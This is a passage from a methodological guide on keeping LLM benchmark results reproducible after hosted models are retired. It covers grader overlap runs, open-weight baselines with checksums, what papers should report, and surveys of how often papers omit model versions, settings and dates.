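If a team has saved the models' answers and the old grader's grades, it can still do much of the comparison between graders after the old one is retired, because the new grader can mark the same answers. Running both graders before the retirement is still useful for new models. For example, a team that uses GPT-4.1 as its grader can grade this month's models with both GPT-4.1 and GPT-6 Luna, the replacement OpenAI recommends, before GPT-4.1 is retired on 14 January. The report should give the change in each tested model's score as well as the overall agreement between the graders.

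When a helper model plays a customer, the team can't insert a new model into an old conversation, because each of the customer's replies depends on what the agent has just written, and the agent's next step depends on the reply. Once the old helper is shut down, the team can get comparable scores only by running every agent again with the new one. For such benchmarks, the team has to do the overlapping run before the shutdown.

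### A local open-weight model as a fixed reference

Researchers can also connect old and new results by including a model that nobody can retire. In *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) recommend an open-weight model as a baseline wherever researchers can choose the model. The team downloads the weights and publishes their checksum, a short code calculated from the file that changes if the file does, so that anyone can confirm they have the same model. Ristea and Mavroudis call a claim "bound" if later readers can recover the system it refers to, as they can with this file, and "unbound" if they cannot, as can happen when a claim refers to a hosted name.

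A local model can help locate the cause of a change. If its score falls between March and September, the likely cause is in the team's own prompts, code or machines. If its score holds steady while a closed model's falls, the cause is more likely on the provider's side. The comparison is more reliable with more questions and when the two models have similar scores. A fault that lowers a stronger model's score by 5 points would barely change the score of a local model that already fails nearly every question.

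A team that uses a local model as its grader can grade every future candidate with the same model. The loss in accuracy can be small, as Grayzel's test on mathematical proofs showed. However, the grader may be too weak to judge answers from much stronger future models. In that case, the team should add a new grader, regrade the saved answers with it, and keep the old grades for comparison.

The main drawbacks of running a model yourself are the hardware and work it requires. Baltes and colleagues give the example of a Llama 3.3 model with 70 billion parameters, whose weights alone fill about 70 gigabytes of memory at 8 bits each, or 140 at 16 bits, which is more than an ordinary computer's graphics card can hold. The International Network warns that reduced precision, software bugs or a badly set up chat template (the format in which the software passes messages to the model) can also make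 a self-hosted model perform worse. It advises comparing a first small run with the developer's published scores.

A new software version or graphics chip can still change the answers, so the team should archive the serving software along with the weights and record the hardware.

Renting an open-weight model from a hosting company is easier than running it locally but gives less protection against changes, because the host can change how it runs the model without notice. A hosted copy is still a reasonable choice for a large run if the team regularly compares its answers with those of a local copy. Even a slow local machine can handle a few hundred short requests for this comparison.

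### What others can reproduce

People mean different things when they call a study reproducible, so for a benchmark on a closed model, it helps to ask exactly what someone is trying to repeat.

| What someone repeats | What they need | After the model retires |
|---|---|---|
| The analysis | Saved answers, grades and code | Still possible |
| The score on the same version | The model, prompts and settings | Usually impossible |
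| The finding on newer models | The questions and a full description of the method | Still possible |

Many studies can be repeated for only a short time, because providers retire the models they used. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) counted 8,931 mentions of specific models in the abstracts of 5,242 papers. For 42% of the mentions, the provider had retired the model before publication or was due to retire it within two years. That share is now out of date, because OpenAI has announced a retirement date for GPT-4o, which had none when the team collected the dates in July 2026. GPT-4o accounts for 1,318 of the mentions. If these are spread over time like the rest, about 950 of them fall within two years of its retirement, which raises the share to about 52%.

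Repeating a score is difficult even before the model is retired. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 studies from two leading software engineering conferences held in 2024. Of the 69 that used OpenAI's models, 18 seemed to come with complete code and data, and only five of those would run. The researchers repeated each of the five 15 to 30 times. They partly reproduced two and could not reproduce the other three. Most of the obstacles, such as missing files and unspecified software versions, were unrelated to language models, but retired models caused problems in at least four of the 18.

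One of the five studies, by Pan and colleagues, reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9% of Python programs into other programming languages. In the 15 reruns, the success rate was never above 56%. Pan and colleagues did not report which snapshot of GPT-4 they had used, so Angermeir and colleagues had to guess. The gap could come from a different snapshot, a difference in the test setup or an error in the original study. Rerunning the tests on the original translations would show whether the setup caused the gap, and would not require access to the model.

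Some researchers may object that only the finding on newer models matters, since nobody will choose GPT-4 for a new project. This is largely right for a reader who has to pick a model today. Checking an old study's analysis cannot show that its conclusion still holds, and a method that works only on one retired snapshot has little practical value.

When a finding fails on a newer model, researchers need to know whether it was ever true. Ahmed and colleagues reported that adding certain information about a program to the prompt helped models summarise it. In the reruns, possibly on a newer version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the method still helped slightly with Java but made summaries of Python and PHP programs worse. The newer version may have needed different prompts, or the original advantage may have been a mistake. Most of the original experiments used the retired Codex model `code-davinci-002`,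 so researchers cannot rerun them to find out which explanation is right. With saved answers, they can at least check the original scores.

The two studies above suggest that it is not safe to assume new models are better at everything. If they were, old results would at least show the minimum that current models can do, according to Angermeir and colleagues. Measuring progress also requires old scores that can be trusted. Saving answers costs almost nothing, so a team can do that and still spend its money on testing newer models.

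### What a report must state

Baltes and colleagues have published some of the most detailed rules for studies that use language models. They wrote the rules for software engineering, but most apply to any benchmark.

| What to report | Status in the guidelines |
|---|---|
| Exact model name and version | Required |
| Settings that the team chose | Required |
| Date of the run | Required |
| All prompts | Required |
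| Settings left at their defaults | Recommended |
| Provider or host | Recommended, and required if timing matters |
| Full requests and answers | Recommended |
| Number of repeats and spread of the scores | Recommended |

For a benchmark on models behind an API, the default settings and the host should be required too, because either can change the score. The report should also state:

- the number of refusals and unfinished answers, and how the team counted them
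- the average number of output tokens for each model
- how often the grader agreed with people
- the result of any repeated questions or tests for change
- the model's retirement date, if the provider has announced one
- for a local model, the checksum, the numerical precision and the serving software

Some studies already do much of this. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) gives identifiers such as `claude-haiku-4-5-20251001` and the temperatures it used for two of its models. For the other two, it gives the reasoning effort instead and explains that changing the temperature was not recommended or not supported. One of those two is `gemini-3-flash-preview`. Google can withdraw preview models at two weeks' notice, so even a precise name may soon be of little use to someone who wants to repeat the test.

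Other bodies are working on similar rules. In early 2026, the US standards agency NIST announced a draft guideline for automated benchmarks in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and asked for comments. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* sets out principles for developers, governments and independent researchers.

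Baltes and colleagues advise reviewers to treat a missing version or setting as a minor problem that the authors can correct. The authors can correct it only if they logged the information during the run. If they used an alias and did not save the model name the API returned, they may be unable to find out which model they tested.

### What papers leave out

Surveys of published papers show that most do not fully follow these rules. *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (Korn, Metzger and colleagues, 2026) covers 286 conference papers, and its results are broadly similar to those from the 85 papers above.

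| Information in the paper | Korn and colleagues | Angermeir and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the model | 92% | 91% |
| Exact version | 16% | not counted for all papers |
| Temperature | at most 46% | 34% |
| Prompts or prompt templates | 75%, at least in part | 59% |

Test dates are rarer still, with a usable one in only about 4% of the papers in Gringras and Salahshoor's audit.

*Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues, 2025) reports version problems in 32% of 640 papers. This seems better than what Korn and colleagues found, but the two surveys used different standards. Korn and colleagues accepted only a specific snapshot or date as a version, while Siddiq and colleagues looked for unclear versions of models, data and software, and their sample included many older papers. In that sample, the share with version problems rose from none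 of the seven papers from 2020 to 41% of those from 2025.

Conferences award badges to papers whose code and data meet certain standards, but a badge is weak evidence that others can repeat the study. Siddiq and colleagues reported version problems in half of the 34 papers from 2025 that had a badge. Angermeir and colleagues found that, about a year after the award, half of the papers with a "reusable" badge had materials that were incomplete, did not run or lacked sufficient instructions.

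Benchmark scores published outside papers come with even less detail. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the results they collected lacked at least one basic setting, usually the temperature or the output limit. Part of this gap is harmless, because some recent models have no adjustable temperature, and the original source may give details that the collected records omit. When a developer and an outside evaluator both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outside evaluators gave 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers gave none.

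The missing details matter because scores often differ. Reuel and colleagues could compare results from several organisations in 181 cases, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than their threshold of 5%. Some of these differences may be due to chance, which their method does not account for, and readers cannot tell which ones without the settings.

### Rewriting a methods sentence

A typical methods section might say, "We used GPT-4o for its cost and speed." This leaves out the snapshot, the dates, the settings and what the model was for. If GPT-4o was the grader, an adequate version could read as follows, with invented figures:

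> We graded 3,000 answers with `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` through OpenAI's own API from 9 to 11 March 2026. We set the temperature to 0 and the output limit to 500 tokens, and list the default values of all other settings in the appendix. The API returned the same model name every time. Twelve responses reached the output limit, and we repeated those requests with a limit of 1,000. In a pilot on 200 answers that people had graded, GPT-4o matched the human grade on 84% (95% interval: 79% to 89%) at $0.01 per answer. The most accurate of our four candidates matched it on 90% at $0.05. Using that model would have cost $120 more, or about $0.67 for each mistake avoided, and we spent the money on human grades for 40 further answers instead. GPT-4o graded the same 50 answers at the start, middle and end of the run, and its grades changed on two. OpenAI will retire this snapshot on 14 January 2027, so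 we also graded all the answers with a local open-weight model, which ranked the tested models in the same order. The archive contains the local model's checksum, our prompts, and every request and raw response.

This is about ten lines longer than the original sentence, and most of it could go in an appendix if space is short. The snapshot, the dates and the agreement with human graders should stay in the main text, because readers need them to judge the scores.

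If GPT-4o was the model under test, its cost and speed would justify choosing it only if the claim were about cheap, fast models. The paragraph would then need to explain why GPT-4o suits that claim.
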